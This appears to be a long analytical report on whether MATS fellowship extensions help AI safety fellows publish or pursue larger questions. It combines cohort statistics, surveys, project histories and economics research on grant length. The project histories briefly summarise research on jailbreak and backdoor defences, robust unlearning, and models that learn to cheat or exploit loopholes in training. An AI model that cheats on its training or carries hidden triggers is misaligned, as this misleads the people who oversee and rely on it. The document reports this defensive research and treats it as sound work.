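The citation averages are slightly higher for fellows who stayed, even in the oldest cohorts. But more of those fellows had published something, which by itself raises the average. If MATS averaged over everyone in each group, including people with no papers, dividing each average by the share who published gives the citations per published fellow.

| Main term | Left | Stayed |
|---|---|---|
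| Winter 2023-24 | 77 | 60 |
| Summer 2024 | 53 | 40 |
| Winter 2024-25 | 15 | 24 |
| Summer 2025 | 2 | 13 |

In the two oldest cohorts, where citations have had time to build up, the fellows who left and still published were cited more than those who stayed. If the extension had mainly led to bigger and more important papers, the fellows who stayed should have been cited more. They are ahead in the newer cohorts, but early citations partly reflect how soon a paper came out.

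I wouldn't be a safe bet to lean on either pattern, since one popular paper can dominate a group this small.

 A single paper with 500 citations would add 20 to the average for 25 fellows.

### The 2025 alumni survey

The gap is smaller in a survey that MATS sent to former fellows in the third quarter of 2025. The analysis matches 106 of the 123 replies to a cohort, and 96 of those came from fellows in the same four main terms and their extensions. The headcounts below are calculated from MATS's percentages.

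| Main term | Any publication, left | Any publication, stayed | Top conference, left | Top conference, stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023-24 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 6 | 3 of 4 |
| Summer 2024 | 7 of 11 | 10 of 12 | 4 of 11 | 6 of 12 |
| Winter 2024-25 | 7 of 10 | 15 of 20 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 20 |
| Summer 2025 | 6 of 15 | 6 of 18 | 2 of 15 | 4 of 18 |
| All four | 26 of 42 (62%) | 35 of 54 (65%) | 13 of 42 (31%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |

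Overall, the share of fellows who had published is only three or four percentage points higher among those who stayed, and among the summer 2025 fellows it is lower. That last row shows how the two groups compared before an extension could have much effect, because the main term ended in late August and the extension had barely begun when the survey went out. The fellows who were about to stay had no lead in publications at that point, but with only 15 and 18 replies from the two groups, a real lead could easily have gone undetected.

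All extensions had ended in the two oldest cohorts. Of the fellows in those cohorts, 13 of the 17 who left had published (76%), compared with 14 of the 16 who stayed (88%). Eight of those who left and nine of those who stayed had published at top conferences. Fellows who stayed did better on both measures, but both differences could easily be due to chance.

Voluntary replies distort these figures badly. All six respondents who left after winter 2023-24 reported a publication, but MATS's record, compiled later, has papers for only 14 of the 26 people in that group. The survey may have counted blog posts that the record leaves out, but successful people were probably more willing to reply. MATS advises treating the survey as an upper bound. If successful people in both groups were more willing to reply, the survey also understates any real difference between the groups, because the unsuccessful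 people who would reveal it don't answer.

The survey also shows that some fellows still had paid research time after leaving MATS. Of the 42 respondents who left after a main term, about 16 had since received funding, including five of the 11 from summer 2024. Some of them may have used a grant to do the same work an extension fellow would have done. Comparing those who left with extension fellows is therefore partly a comparison of two ways to get more research time, which would make the extension look less useful than it is.

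### Would the same fellows have published anyway?

Part of the gap is surely a selection effect. MATS describes extension fellows as coming from the strongest in the main term, and if that is right, they should publish more than fellows who didn't stay, even if the extension does nothing.

A fellow's chance of publishing is partly predictable before the fellowship starts. MATS predicted later publication from applications alone, using education, experience, a coding test and, for recent cohorts, reviewers' scores. Given one fellow who published and one who did not, the predictions ranked the one who published higher 72 to 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures overstate the predictions' accuracy, because MATS tested them on the same fellows it had used to build them. In the two latest cohorts, the applicant's existing publication record was the most useful predictor.

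Fellows' and mentors' own choices probably account for more of the selection than the Research Plan does. Plan scores have almost no relationship with whether a fellow publishes, and MATS found equally little relationship with the number of papers, with correlations between −0.04 and 0.04. A fellow whose experiments are going well in week eight is already closer to a paper, wants to stay, and has a mentor who is eager to continue. One whose idea has just failed may prefer to leave.

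Selection can also make the fellows who left look more successful, because a fellow who has finished a paper or accepted a job by week ten has less need of an extension.

Suppose the extension has no effect and sorting produces the whole gap, with strong fellows publishing 85% of the time and everyone else 50%. To get the observed rates of 75% for fellows who stayed and 59% for those who left, about 71% of those who stayed would have to be strong, compared with 27% of those who left. That is heavy sorting for a programme that accepts four in five applicants, so the extension probably does have some effect on publication. But the 85% and 50% rates are invented, and a wider difference between them would require less sorting.

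Adjusting for what MATS knows about its applicants would not solve the problem. In MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, information from applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in three successive cohorts. The adjustment would miss most of what distinguishes fellows during the term, such as a good match with a mentor or a project that happens to work.

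A better approach is to compare applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* recommends this for fellowship admissions, after finding that none of the 17 programmes it audited had published any comparison group. The same method would suit extensions. It relies on borderline decisions being close to arbitrary, and the audit gives some evidence that judgements of junior researchers are noisy enough for this. When a senior researcher looked back at 60 junior researchers, the later ratings differed from the original ones by a standard deviation of 1.37 points out of ten, and one of the two strongest performers had first been rated below average.

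MATS would need about 150 fellows in each group to reliably detect a true difference between 60% and 75%. It turns down roughly 19 extension applicants per cohort, so it would need eight cohorts even if it used all of them and not only the near misses. Pooling data with Pivotal and other programmes that offer extensions would help.

Even if the extension caused the entire gap, its effect on publication would be modest. A difference of 15 to 20 percentage points means one additional fellow with a paper for every five to seven extensions. At today's maximum of $94,080 for six months of stipend and compute, each additional published fellow costs roughly half a million dollars. Getting more people to a first paper is therefore a weak justification for the money by itself. This estimate leaves out second papers, better papers, training and help finding a job, all of which may matter more.

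### Do the numbers look like finishing or growing?

If fellows mostly use an extension to finish their projects, it should help people with no paper publish one. The number of papers the typical published fellow has, and the attention those papers get, shouldn't change much. If fellows mostly use it to expand their projects, they should publish fewer papers at first, then some more influential ones.

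Most of the data are consistent with fellows using the extension to finish existing work. Among summer 2025 fellows, the median number of papers was one for those who stayed and zero for those who left. In the two winter cohorts, the median was the same for both groups, but more of the fellows who stayed had at least one paper. Citations per published fellow in the oldest cohorts don't suggest that the extension produced more influential work. Spring 2024 fellows said they spent the extension completing experiments and writing them up.

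The summer 2024 cohort is the exception. The typical fellow who stayed had three papers, compared with one for those who left, and finishing a single project doesn't take three papers. Some of these fellows may have built a series of papers on a first result, or moved to new questions. But they may also have joined other people's projects, or published the later papers in jobs they took after the extension. The paper count doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, and each of the three papers could address only a small question.

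An earlier survey, which covers main terms and extensions together, gives a similar impression. Of 72 former fellows who replied to MATS in 2024, 68% had published alignment research, most often as a post on the forum LessWrong. Almost a quarter said that MATS had brought a publication forward by at least a month, while 8% said that it had made the quality "much higher". One respondent had about ten ideas for independent projects and planned to start with the quicker ones, which suggests that people without a deadline don't necessarily start with their largest question.

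MATS now tells job applicants that fellows typically finish the extension with at least one paper at a major machine learning conference. Its own data do not yet support that claim. In May 2026, about two months after a six-month extension would have ended, 28 of the 75 fellows who had stayed on after summer 2025 had no recorded paper of any kind. Some may have been waiting for reviews or partway through something larger, but in a publication count they look the same as fellows who achieved nothing.

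MATS's headline totals are even less informative because they combine fellows who left with fellows who stayed. MATS counted more than 115 papers and 5,200 citations when it recruited for its winter 2026 term, and more than 150 papers and 7,400 citations in its next call.

LASR Labs shows how much a paper count depends on how a programme organises its work. It advertises no extension, yet academic workshops accepted all five of its 2024 papers. The following year, it had three papers in the main NeurIPS conference, including one chosen for a talk. Its teams of three or four people work for 13 weeks, which comes to 39 to 52 weeks of labour per paper. A MATS fellow working alone through a ten-week term and a six-month extension puts in about 36 weeks. A team can therefore match that labour within a single term if the work can be done in parallel. Teams gain much less when each experiment depends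 on the last, and an extension should matter most for questions of that kind.

The available data may also be too recent to include large projects. In the comments on *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, MATS co-director Ryan Kidd wrote that MATS's most important results, including field-defining research, typically appear six to 18 months after the programme. Fellows who stayed after summer 2025 have only recently entered that period. Kidd added that MATS was working on a new analysis of its impact.

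A more direct test would compare documents that MATS already has. Reviewers who didn't know which fellows had stayed could read each fellow's Research Plan, poster and later publications, and judge whether the final work answered the original question, a larger version of it or a different one.

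## What do the histories of individual projects show?

For a few projects, the public documents are good enough to compare the earlier and later research questions by hand. A reader can take two dated documents, such as an early forum post and a later paper, and write the question behind each as a single sentence. If the same sentence fits both, the researchers used the extra time to finish. If the questions differ, the project grew if a full answer to the later one would also answer the earlier one, and changed if it would not.

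A project's history is evidence about extra time only if the researchers' own account or a grant record also links the project to an extension or a grant. Four projects have such a link.

### From testing whether a model has forgotten to making it forget

In February 2024, during MATS's winter term, Aengus Lynch, Phillip Guo, Aidan Ewart and two advisers posted *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*. Unlearning means training a model to lose a piece of knowledge, such as how to make a weapon. Other researchers had trained a model to forget the Harry Potter books and judged the result mainly by one score, which Lynch's team thought overstated how well the method worked. The team tried harder tests, such as asking questions in other languages, using jailbreak prompts, reminding the model of the content and briefly retraining it. They concluded that the field needed better tests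 and unlearning methods.

Five months later, as the extension was ending, the same three fellows and a larger group published *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024). Their method attacks a model's activations, the numbers its layers pass to one another, instead of its prompts. For a given prompt, an attacking program looks for a small change to the activations that makes a harmful answer likely. Training then adjusts the model until it gives a harmless answer even with that change in place.

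The team tried this method on three problems. On jailbreaks, it roughly matched or beat a leading defence, with over 700 times fewer passes through the model. On backdoors (hidden triggers that switch on bad behaviour), it worked on all five models tested, where the standard method alone mostly failed. Unlearning was harder. When the team retrained models on just two examples of the forgotten material, ordinary methods lost 75% of what they had achieved, and the new method lost 60%.

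Apart from one comparison that needed more computing power, every experiment ran on a single GPU, and each training run took less than 12 hours. A fellow could have run any one of these experiments in the main term, but would not have had time to run them all. Five of the six main contributors were at MATS. If all five worked on the project throughout the 16-week extension, they put in about 80 weeks of work, eight times what one fellow has in a ten-week term.

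The team got part of its funding from Open Philanthropy and its compute from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Lynch also had the six-month Long-Term Future Fund grant for the MATS extension.

Whether the project grew depends on which document counts as its beginning. If it began with the February paper, the project changed from checking whether a model has forgotten to making a model forget. Some of the old work carried over, since the July paper again tests a model on Harry Potter in Spanish, with jailbreak prompts and with passages from the books.

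The project could also be dated from a paper by the fellows' adviser, on which none of the fellows was an author. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024), published earlier that year, describes a version of the method in which the attacker pushes the model away from good answers without aiming at any particular bad one. Compared with that paper, the July project was an expansion, because it applied an existing method to three problems and several new models.

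The third candidate is Lynch's grant, which Longterm Wiki dates to January 2024 and already mentions latent adversarial training. Judged against the grant, the fellows finished what one of them had planned. If the date is right, Lynch had money for the larger project within about a month of starting the main term, early enough to plan around it. But Lynch was one of six main contributors, and the method came from a mentor who would probably have pursued it anyway.

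The mentor's plans also went beyond the extension. In *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, a talk given just before the July paper came out, Casper (2024) presented the two versions as past and present work. His next project, with Zora Che, would test whether a model that resists attacks on its activations and weights also resists unforeseen prompts. Ewart co-wrote the paper that followed in 2025, so at least one fellow stayed with the agenda for another project.

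Publishing took longer than the extension. Ewart, Sheshadri and colleagues presented the work at a NeurIPS workshop in 2024, and Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues published the journal version in 2025.

### From controlling where a model learns to making unlearning last

That October, another MATS team adopted this test, retraining a model on two examples, to check a very different approach to the same problem (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024, *Gradient Routing*).

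Training a neural network makes small corrections to its weights after each example. Normally any example can change any part of the network. Gradient routing blocks some of the corrections, so that chosen examples change only a chosen part. If all of a model's information about viruses ends up in one part, its developers can delete that part.

The project seems to have started small. Before anyone had thought of gradient routing, Edmund Mills wrote methods for controlling how a network represents handwritten digits, according to the team. The paper's first experiment still uses digits, training a small network to store 0 to 4 in one half of its internal representation and 5 to 9 in the other.

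The team then moved to language models. They trained a small one on children's stories and tried to remove what it had learned from stories about forests and trees. When they had labelled only some of those stories, gradient routing removed more than retraining without the labelled ones did, apparently because related knowledge collected in the same region of the model. But it also made the model worse on other stories. The team also trained a simulated agent to head for one kind of square on a grid and avoid another, even though they could rarely check which kind it had reached.

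The largest experiment used a model with 700 million parameters. The team routed 20 words and word fragments related to virology to one region of the model, deleted that region, and retrained the model on two examples. The model's error remained 0.18 higher than before on hazardous biology texts and 0.03 higher on ordinary text.

The team thanks Neel Nanda for a grant through Manifund that made experiments on larger models possible. This is unusually direct evidence, because the researchers themselves say what the grant paid for. MATS and the Long-Term Future Fund also supported the work. The project clearly grew, but the team doesn't say which experiments came after the main term.

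*mats program*, a list of posts on mentor Alexander Turner's website, The Pond, shows how the team's work continued. The team posted about gradient routing on 5 December 2024 and about a further use of it on 16 December. The list's next post on unlearning, dated 13 June 2025, is about a different method.

Gradient routing has to be part of a model's training from the start, so it can't help with a model that already exists. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) looked for a method that could. They first asked why unlearning is so easy to undo. They trained a model that knew English and Korean to imitate one that had never been trained on Korean, until the two gave almost identical answers. With a little retraining, the first model quickly recovered its Korean, while a blank model trained to imitate the same teacher was much slower to learn it. The first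 model's weights still held knowledge of Korean that tests of its answers didn't detect.

This suggested a remedy, which is to make a model unlearn something and then train a blank model to imitate it, a process known as distillation. Training from scratch is expensive, so the team also tried damaging the old model instead of replacing it:

new weights = (1 − α) × old weights + α × β × random noise

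Setting α to 0 leaves the model unchanged, and setting both α and β to 1 erases everything it learned. A higher α makes the unlearning harder to undo, but repairing the model then takes more compute. At its strongest, the method was as robust as retraining without the unwanted data and used 60 to 80% as much compute.

The results were weaker on a realistic test. With a 2-billion-parameter model and questions about dangerous biology and hacking, the method again slowed relearning, but the model scored nearly 5% lower on general knowledge. Other methods had a similar trade-off. The team suspects that it trained the model too little, using only 0.015% as much text as the original training, and expects that an AI company could do better. Answering the question now required more than a fellowship could pay for, so a host organisation would help this project more than another six months of stipend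 would.

The team did the work during the MATS programme, and Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund supported Bruce Lee, the lead author. Only three of the nine authors, including Turner, had worked on gradient routing. The continuity between projects came mostly from a mentor's interest in a problem, with new fellows taking over much of the work, and extensions for individual fellows explain only part of it.

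### A theory project from 2026

*Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory*, a forum post from 16 October 2026, comes from the extension after MATS's winter 2026 term. Richard Ngo was the mentor. By then, MATS was paying for extensions itself.

The post is about people, or AI systems, who fail to cooperate with themselves over time. Economists usually attribute such failures to shifting preferences, as when someone plans to save money tomorrow but would rather spend it when tomorrow comes. The post discusses a different cause, which is that people whose preferences never change may still not trust their future selves to carry out a plan. Suppose Anna threatens to cancel a deal if Ben cheats, though cancelling would hurt her too. If she doubts that she would go through with it, her threat is worth little.

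The author's earlier post presented a toy model of self-sabotage. The later one covers games with many stages, in which players see each other's moves. It starts from the one-shot deviation principle, a standard result that a strategy is normally the best available if the player can't gain by departing from it once and then going back to it. The post adapts this principle to describe players who get stuck in bad outcomes because they don't trust their later selves. The author hopes these variants will eventually contribute to a theory of credible threats.

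This project grew in scope, since the new framework is meant to cover a much wider range of situations than the toy model. It may still lead nowhere. The author calls the central definition tentative, and the hoped-for theory of threats does not exist yet. The project has so far produced no conference papers.

### The four projects compared

| Project | Earlier question | Later question | Outcome | Known funders |
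|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent adversarial training | Has a model really forgotten what it was trained to forget? | Can training remove harmful behaviour so that it stays removed? | Changed | Long-Term Future Fund, Open Philanthropy |
| Gradient routing | Can we control how a small network represents digits? | Can we control where any network learns an ability, and then delete it? | Grew | MATS, Manifund, Long-Term Future Fund |
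| Distillation and unlearning | Can we control where any network learns an ability, and then delete it? | Can we make unlearning last in a model that already exists? | Changed | Open Philanthropy, Long-Term Future Fund |
| Intrapersonal game theory | How can an agent sabotage itself? | How do agents who distrust their later selves act in games with many stages? | Grew | MATS |

The latent adversarial training project became more ambitious when it changed from a set of tests to a method, because a method can fail in ways that tests can't. It is harder to say whether the distillation project became more ambitious, because it dropped two of the three uses of gradient routing but took on a more practical version of the third.

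All four teams did more than finish a first result, whereas most fellows in the spring 2024 extension described using the time mostly to finish one. This is probably because projects are easier to trace when they produce a second paper or post. The four cases show that fellows can use extra time to take on larger questions, but not how often they do.

### Continuations with no clear link to extra funding

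Other well-known projects made similar progress but have no documented link to an extension or grant. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for steering a language model's behaviour by adding a fixed pattern to its activations. Earlier work by Turner and others had used a single pair of prompts and one old model. The new method averaged over hundreds of pairs, and the team tested it on seven behaviours, including flattery and refusal, in two sizes of Llama 2. The researchers thank the MATS team for its support but mention no extension or grant. By the later version of the paper, Nina Panickssery and two of her five co-authors were at Anthropic. Even if she had also had an extension, the paper would not show how much the work owed to MATS and how much to a new employer with more colleagues and equipment.

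MATS counts the founding of Decode Research, which builds tools for looking inside AI models, as a success of the spring 2024 extension, but also lists it among the results of the summer 2024 cohort. The founder may have taken part in both, so the extension's role is unclear. Either way, founding an organisation doesn't show what happened to a research question.

A project by Azarbal and co-authors changed direction in 2025, more sharply than most fellowship-style projects do. They first found that a certain way of retraining a model could make it more likely to cheat, even when every example it learned from was honest. They later turned a related procedure into a training method meant to prevent bad behaviour. It is unclear who paid for the time between these two pieces of work.

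Two recent projects grew out of even shorter periods of work. *Steering RL Training*, a comparison of ways to stop models exploiting loopholes in their training, began in the online exploration phase of Nanda's stream, before the main term. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes a follow-up to a LASR Labs project on activation oracles, which are models trained to explain what is happening inside another model. Raffaello Fornasiere and colleagues gave one model a fixation on Italian food and another a fixation on submarines, then built an oracle from each. Each oracle tended to miss the fixation of the model it was built from but notice the other model's. The team saw the same pattern in 20 further models that had been taught secret words. LASR has no funded extension, so the follow-up may well have been unpaid. If so, it shows that follow-up research doesn't always need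 a programme's money.

### What published histories leave out

The biggest gap in the evidence is probably that none of these projects is a documented failure. Some of the fellows with no recorded paper may have attempted the largest questions in their cohort. If those attempts failed, the only record may be a plan in MATS's files.

Even the successful projects show signs of work that failed. Sheshadri and colleagues mention in a footnote that combining their method with the leading defence made training unstable, so they dropped the combination. The July paper also contains nothing about the second project in Lynch's grant, on model personas, which may have stopped or continued under another name.

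Researchers also write their introductions last, when they know which results worked, so a year of false starts can read like a plan. Their tone can change when they talk about the work later. The July paper presents the work as a response to a clear gap in earlier research. Some months later, Casper told an audience that he had joined the "arms race" over jailbreaks "somewhat to my chagrin", though he was still excited about the method.

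Improvements in AI tools also complicate comparisons across years. The mathematics in the game theory post was developed with substantial help from AI. A fellow in 2026 can attempt six-month projects that would have been infeasible in 2024, so later projects may look more ambitious even if extensions have no effect on ambition.

### A blind comparison of a whole cohort

A fair test would include every fellow in a cohort, whatever became of their project. The summer 2025 MATS cohort would suit this test well. Each fellow was supposed to write a Research Plan, and *MATS 8.0 Research Projects* (Michala, Filan and Kidd, 2025) reports that all 98 contributed to the poster session. MATS's publication data cover 96 of them.

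MATS could start in February 2027, 18 months after that main term ended, to give larger projects time to produce results. It would ask each fellow to choose one piece of work done since the plan, finished or not. It would ask for only one because fellows who stayed have had more chances to produce something impressive. Fellows with nothing to publish would write a page on what they tried and why it stopped.

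Someone outside MATS would then reduce each plan and each later piece of work to a question of one or two sentences, with a short note on the evidence needed to answer it. They would leave out names, employers and dates, and would also have to replace the names of AI models, since readers could tell from a 2026 model which document came second.

Reviewers would see each pair in random order, without knowing which question came first or whether the fellow had stayed. They would judge whether the two questions are the same, one contains the other, or they are unrelated. They would also estimate how uncertain each question is and how long a competent researcher would need to answer it. Hiding the order matters because most people expect research to progress and would see growth in any later document. Two reviewers should judge each pair independently, to check whether people can agree on these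 judgments.

Fellows who worked together should count as one project. Otherwise a single paper like the one on latent adversarial training would count as five cases of growth. MATS should also ask who employed each fellow and how many months they worked on the question, so it can look separately at people who moved to a company.

At an hour per pair, having two reviewers for each of the 96 fellows would take 192 hours in total, or about five weeks of one person's time, and would cost far less than a single extension. But the result would be imprecise, because only 21 of the 96 left after the main term. If 20% of those who left had moved to a larger question, the test could reliably detect a difference only if about 50% or more of those who stayed had done so. With three cohorts of the same size, the smallest detectable gap would fall from 30 percentage points to about 17, or to somewhat above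 17 if each shared project is counted only once.

Comparing fellows' projects with their own original plans would account for some fellows being more ambitious from the start, but selection would still be a problem. A fellow whose project suddenly looks promising has more reason both to extend the fellowship and to take on a larger question.

The same reviewers could test whether extensions affect the first choice of project. If the prospect of a paid extension makes fellows bolder, their Research Plans should have become more ambitious after MATS began paying for extensions, probably in 2025. Reviewers could rate plans from before and after the change without knowing the year. Better AI tools would probably have made the later plans somewhat more ambitious anyway, so a small increase would be weak evidence. But if the plans had not become more ambitious at all, it would be hard to argue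 that the prospect of more time had changed what fellows attempt.

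## What does research on longer grants in other sciences show?

Nobody has run such a comparison on AI safety fellows, but economists have studied whether scientists in other fields take more risks when their funding is more secure. Some do, though the clearest evidence comes from established scientists with years of funding ahead of them. Fellows are junior, have no job security and get months of funding, so only some of the findings apply to them.

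### Why early failure has to be safe

Much of this research builds on the model in *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011), in which a researcher works for two periods and can use a familiar method or a new one in each. The new method is less likely to succeed at first, but trying it shows whether it is worth using again.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the familiar method succeeds half the time. The new method has a 50% chance of being good, meaning that it succeeds 80% of the time, and otherwise it never succeeds. Its chance of success in the first period is therefore 0.4. If it succeeds, the researcher knows it is good and uses it again; otherwise, the researcher goes back to the familiar method. The expected number of successes over the two periods is 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.02, compared with 1.00 for using the familiar method twice.

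The new method is slightly better, but whether the researcher tries it depends on how the funder pays. The table gives the researcher's expected income if the funder pays $1 for each success that counts.

| What the funder pays for | Familiar method | New method first |
|---|---|---|
| Every success, with both periods guaranteed | $1.00 | $1.02 |
| Every success, but an early failure ends the funding | $0.75 | $0.72 |
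| Success in the first period only | $0.50 | $0.40 |
| Success in the second period only, with both periods guaranteed | $0.50 | $0.62 |

If an early failure ends the funding, the researcher does better with the familiar method, because the new one fails more often in the first period. Paying only for later success makes the new method much more attractive, because that is when the researcher benefits from what they learned.

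A researcher with guaranteed funding and no reward for success might do nothing. In Manso's model, the funder sees results but not effort. The threat of losing funding discourages both idleness and exploration, so removing it can help or hurt. A reward for later success discourages idleness without punishing early failure. The contract that Manso finds best for encouraging exploration pays more to someone who fails and then succeeds than to someone who succeeds and then fails.

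Manso also shows that a series of short contracts can't fully replace a long one, because a contract covering only the first period has to base pay on that period's results. If it pays for success, it favours the familiar method, but if it pays for failure, it encourages idleness.

In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso tested the theory in a laboratory. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Incentives for Innovation* (2008), participants ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 periods. One group got a fixed wage, another a share of all profits, and a third a share of the profits from the second half only. The third group innovated more and performed better than the other two.

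A main term followed by an extension has the same two-period structure, and a fellow who thinks an early failure will rule out an extension has the same reason to choose a safe project. But a stipend is a fixed wage, which did worse in the laboratory than pay for later success. Fellows' later rewards are mostly jobs and reputation, which a programme doesn't control. Programmes have an advantage over the funder in the model because mentors can see how fellows work. Manso notes that a funder with better information about effort can rely less on results, so a programme can support a careful project even if it fails.

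The model's treatment of time fits fellowships less well. It assumes that one period is long enough to find out whether the new method works, but ten weeks may not be. Learning is also worth more when there is more time to use it. In the example, guaranteeing three periods raises the new method's advantage from 0.02 successes to 0.14. A fellow with six months left has little time to use what they learned from a failed project, although their mentor or the next cohort might benefit.

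### Scientists with five years and a lenient first review

In 1980, the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. Reviewers advised him to drop the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into it anyway, though by his own account failure would have ended his NIH funding. Within four years he had strong evidence that the method worked. The NIH renewed his grant, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

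*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) examines whether scientists take more risks when failure has milder consequences for them. It studies 73 life scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private research organisation, appointed between 1993 and 1995. HHMI typically appoints scientists for five years, lets them change direction freely and gives them two more years of funding if it doesn't renew their appointment. NIH grants are typically shorter, pay for a specified project and stop if the renewal application fails.

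HHMI's first review was also lenient. HHMI ended 15.5% of appointments at that stage, and the quality of a scientist's recent papers had no detectable effect on the decision. At the second review, it ended 28% of the remaining appointments, and publications did affect the decision.

The comparison group was 393 winners of early-career prizes, who depended on outside grants, mainly from the NIH. The HHMI scientists were stronger to begin with, averaging 8.5 papers among the most-cited 1% in their field, compared with 3.7 for the prizewinners. Azoulay and colleagues therefore estimated each person's chance of an HHMI appointment from their publications, NIH funding, type of laboratory and personal characteristics. They gave more weight to prizewinners who resembled the HHMI scientists, and left out 49 people who had no good counterpart. They compared how the two groups' output changed after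 the appointments, which removes the effect of any fixed differences between individuals.

By this method, an HHMI appointment raised a scientist's total number of papers by 39%, papers in the most-cited 5% by 55%, and papers in the top 1% by 97%. HHMI scientists also moved further from their earlier topics.

If the HHMI scientists were taking more risks, they should also have failed more often. They published about a third more papers that ranked below their own least-cited earlier work, which Azoulay and colleagues take as evidence that HHMI hadn't simply picked rising stars. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the HHMI scientists' total output was also about 25% higher in the same kind of comparison, so poorly cited papers made up only a slightly larger share of it. The increase in top papers is much harder to explain by higher output alone.

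The main doubt is still whether selection explains the result. Matching can only account for what the researchers could measure, and HHMI's judges may have been good at spotting people who were about to try something new. The appointments also came with generous budgets and detailed feedback from leading scientists. Per dollar, HHMI scientists published no more than those funded by the NIH. Even if the appointments caused the improvement, the study can't separate the effect of longer funding from the effects of money, freedom and feedback.

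The most relevant result for fellows is how long the benefits took to appear. The two groups published at similar rates for about three years, and the HHMI scientists pulled ahead only four to five years after their appointments. Even a twelve-month extension would have ended long before then. The delay also makes the citation counts for MATS's oldest cohorts less discouraging, because two years may be too soon to see the benefits of bolder research. But the HHMI result gives no reason to expect the same benefits from a few months of security. MATS turns down about a fifth of extension applicants after a single short term, a larger share than HHMI turned down at its first review, which usually came after five years.

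The freedom to change direction applies more directly to fellows, because it doesn't require years of funding. A fellow can abandon a failing project in week six if the programme has backed the person rather than the project.

### Longer grants and job security

Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, avoided the selection problem by randomly assigning hypothetical grants. They asked 4,175 professors at about 150 American institutions to imagine receiving a grant of between $100,000 and $2 million, lasting two to ten years. The professors then chose the two most important changes the grant would allow them to make, from a list of five: riskier projects, faster work, new directions, larger versions of current projects, or more accurate results.

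On average, grant length had no detectable effect on whether professors chose riskier projects, but the effect differed between those with tenure, a permanent post that is very hard to lose, and those without it. The effect of doubling a grant's length on the share choosing riskier projects was about seven percentage points higher for tenured professors than for the rest. Since 59% of the sample had tenure and the average effect was close to zero, this implies a rise of about four points for tenured professors and no rise for the others.

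Longer grants made both groups less concerned with speed. Doubling the length cut the share who chose faster work by about four percentage points, from an average of 36%. All these effects are small. Myers and Tham estimate changes of only one or two points for the differences usually found between real grants.

Larger grants made professors slightly more likely to expand their current projects and slightly less likely to pursue new directions, a choice that fellows also face.

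These are answers to a hypothetical question, and only about 3% of the professors who received the survey completed it. Respondents resembled non-respondents in funding and publications, but nobody knows whether they would have behaved as they said. The hypothetical grant was also unexpected and came on top of any existing funding.

Untenured professors are the closest match for fellows, and the result for them is discouraging. Someone whose job depends on a review next year may gain little from a grant that lasts ten years instead of five, and a fellow who needs a job by the summer is in a similar position. However, the shortest hypothetical grant in the study lasted two years, which is already enough for most projects, so the study provides almost no evidence about going from ten weeks to nine months. That change allows projects that couldn't be done before, whatever the fellow's attitude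 to risk.

Professors also valued money far more than time. They would have given up only about $57,000 of an average $782,000 grant to make it a year longer. This result doesn't carry over to fellows, because most professors have a university salary and can keep working when a grant runs out. A fellow lives on the stipend, so extra months without extra money are of little use.

Studies of tenure also suggest that security matters. Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found that professors produced more novel, high-risk research after getting tenure, but fewer highly cited papers. Their sample included more than 12,000 professors, according to Kellogg Insight's *Is Tenure a Golden Age for Research?* (2025). HHMI scientists, by contrast, wrote more highly cited papers, possibly because HHMI combined early security with a demanding second review, as Manso's theory recommends, while tenure removes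 most of the later pressure. HHMI's money and careful selection could explain the difference equally well.

Some evidence suggests that younger researchers respond to long grants too. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) describes a study of the European Research Council, whose grants can last five years. Early-career recipients were more likely to do risky research than unsuccessful applicants, while senior recipients were not. The study compared having a grant with not having one, so it doesn't isolate the effect of length. The result is also compatible with the survey of American professors, because five years of funding gives a young researcher a good deal of job security, which six months does not.

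### What happens when funding stops for a month

The evidence closest to a fellow's situation comes from interruptions in funding. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) examines NIH grants that the agency eventually renewed, sometimes late. More than a fifth had a funding gap of over 30 days. The researchers used tax and employment records to compare staff in laboratories that had such a gap with staff in similar laboratories that had none.

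In laboratories with only one major NIH grant, a funding gap made staff three percentage points more likely to have no job in the United States, an increase of about 40%. The increase was largest for graduate students and postdocs, at 6.1 points, or about 60%, while faculty members kept their jobs. About 70% of the trainees who dropped out of US employment because of a gap appear to have left the country, and nearly all of them published less.

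A second major grant protected everyone in the laboratory from the effects of a funding gap. In laboratories without a second major grant, gaps of more than 90 days did no more damage than shorter ones. Tham and colleagues conclude that universities and laboratory heads can't cover even a short gap. The people affected also didn't know when or whether the money would arrive.

Fellows waiting for a follow-on grant face the same uncertainty, usually with no second source of income. If short gaps harm them as much as they harm postdocs, cutting a three-month wait to six weeks may not help much, but paying them throughout the wait would. The break before the MATS extension is normally shorter than the gaps studied here.

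Unlike laboratory staff, who may have expected their grant to continue, fellows know from the first day when their term will end and can look for other work. The study also measured whether people stayed in research, not how ambitious their research was. Bridge funding could keep many fellows in the field without making their research more ambitious.

### Renewal can punish the projects that long grants encourage

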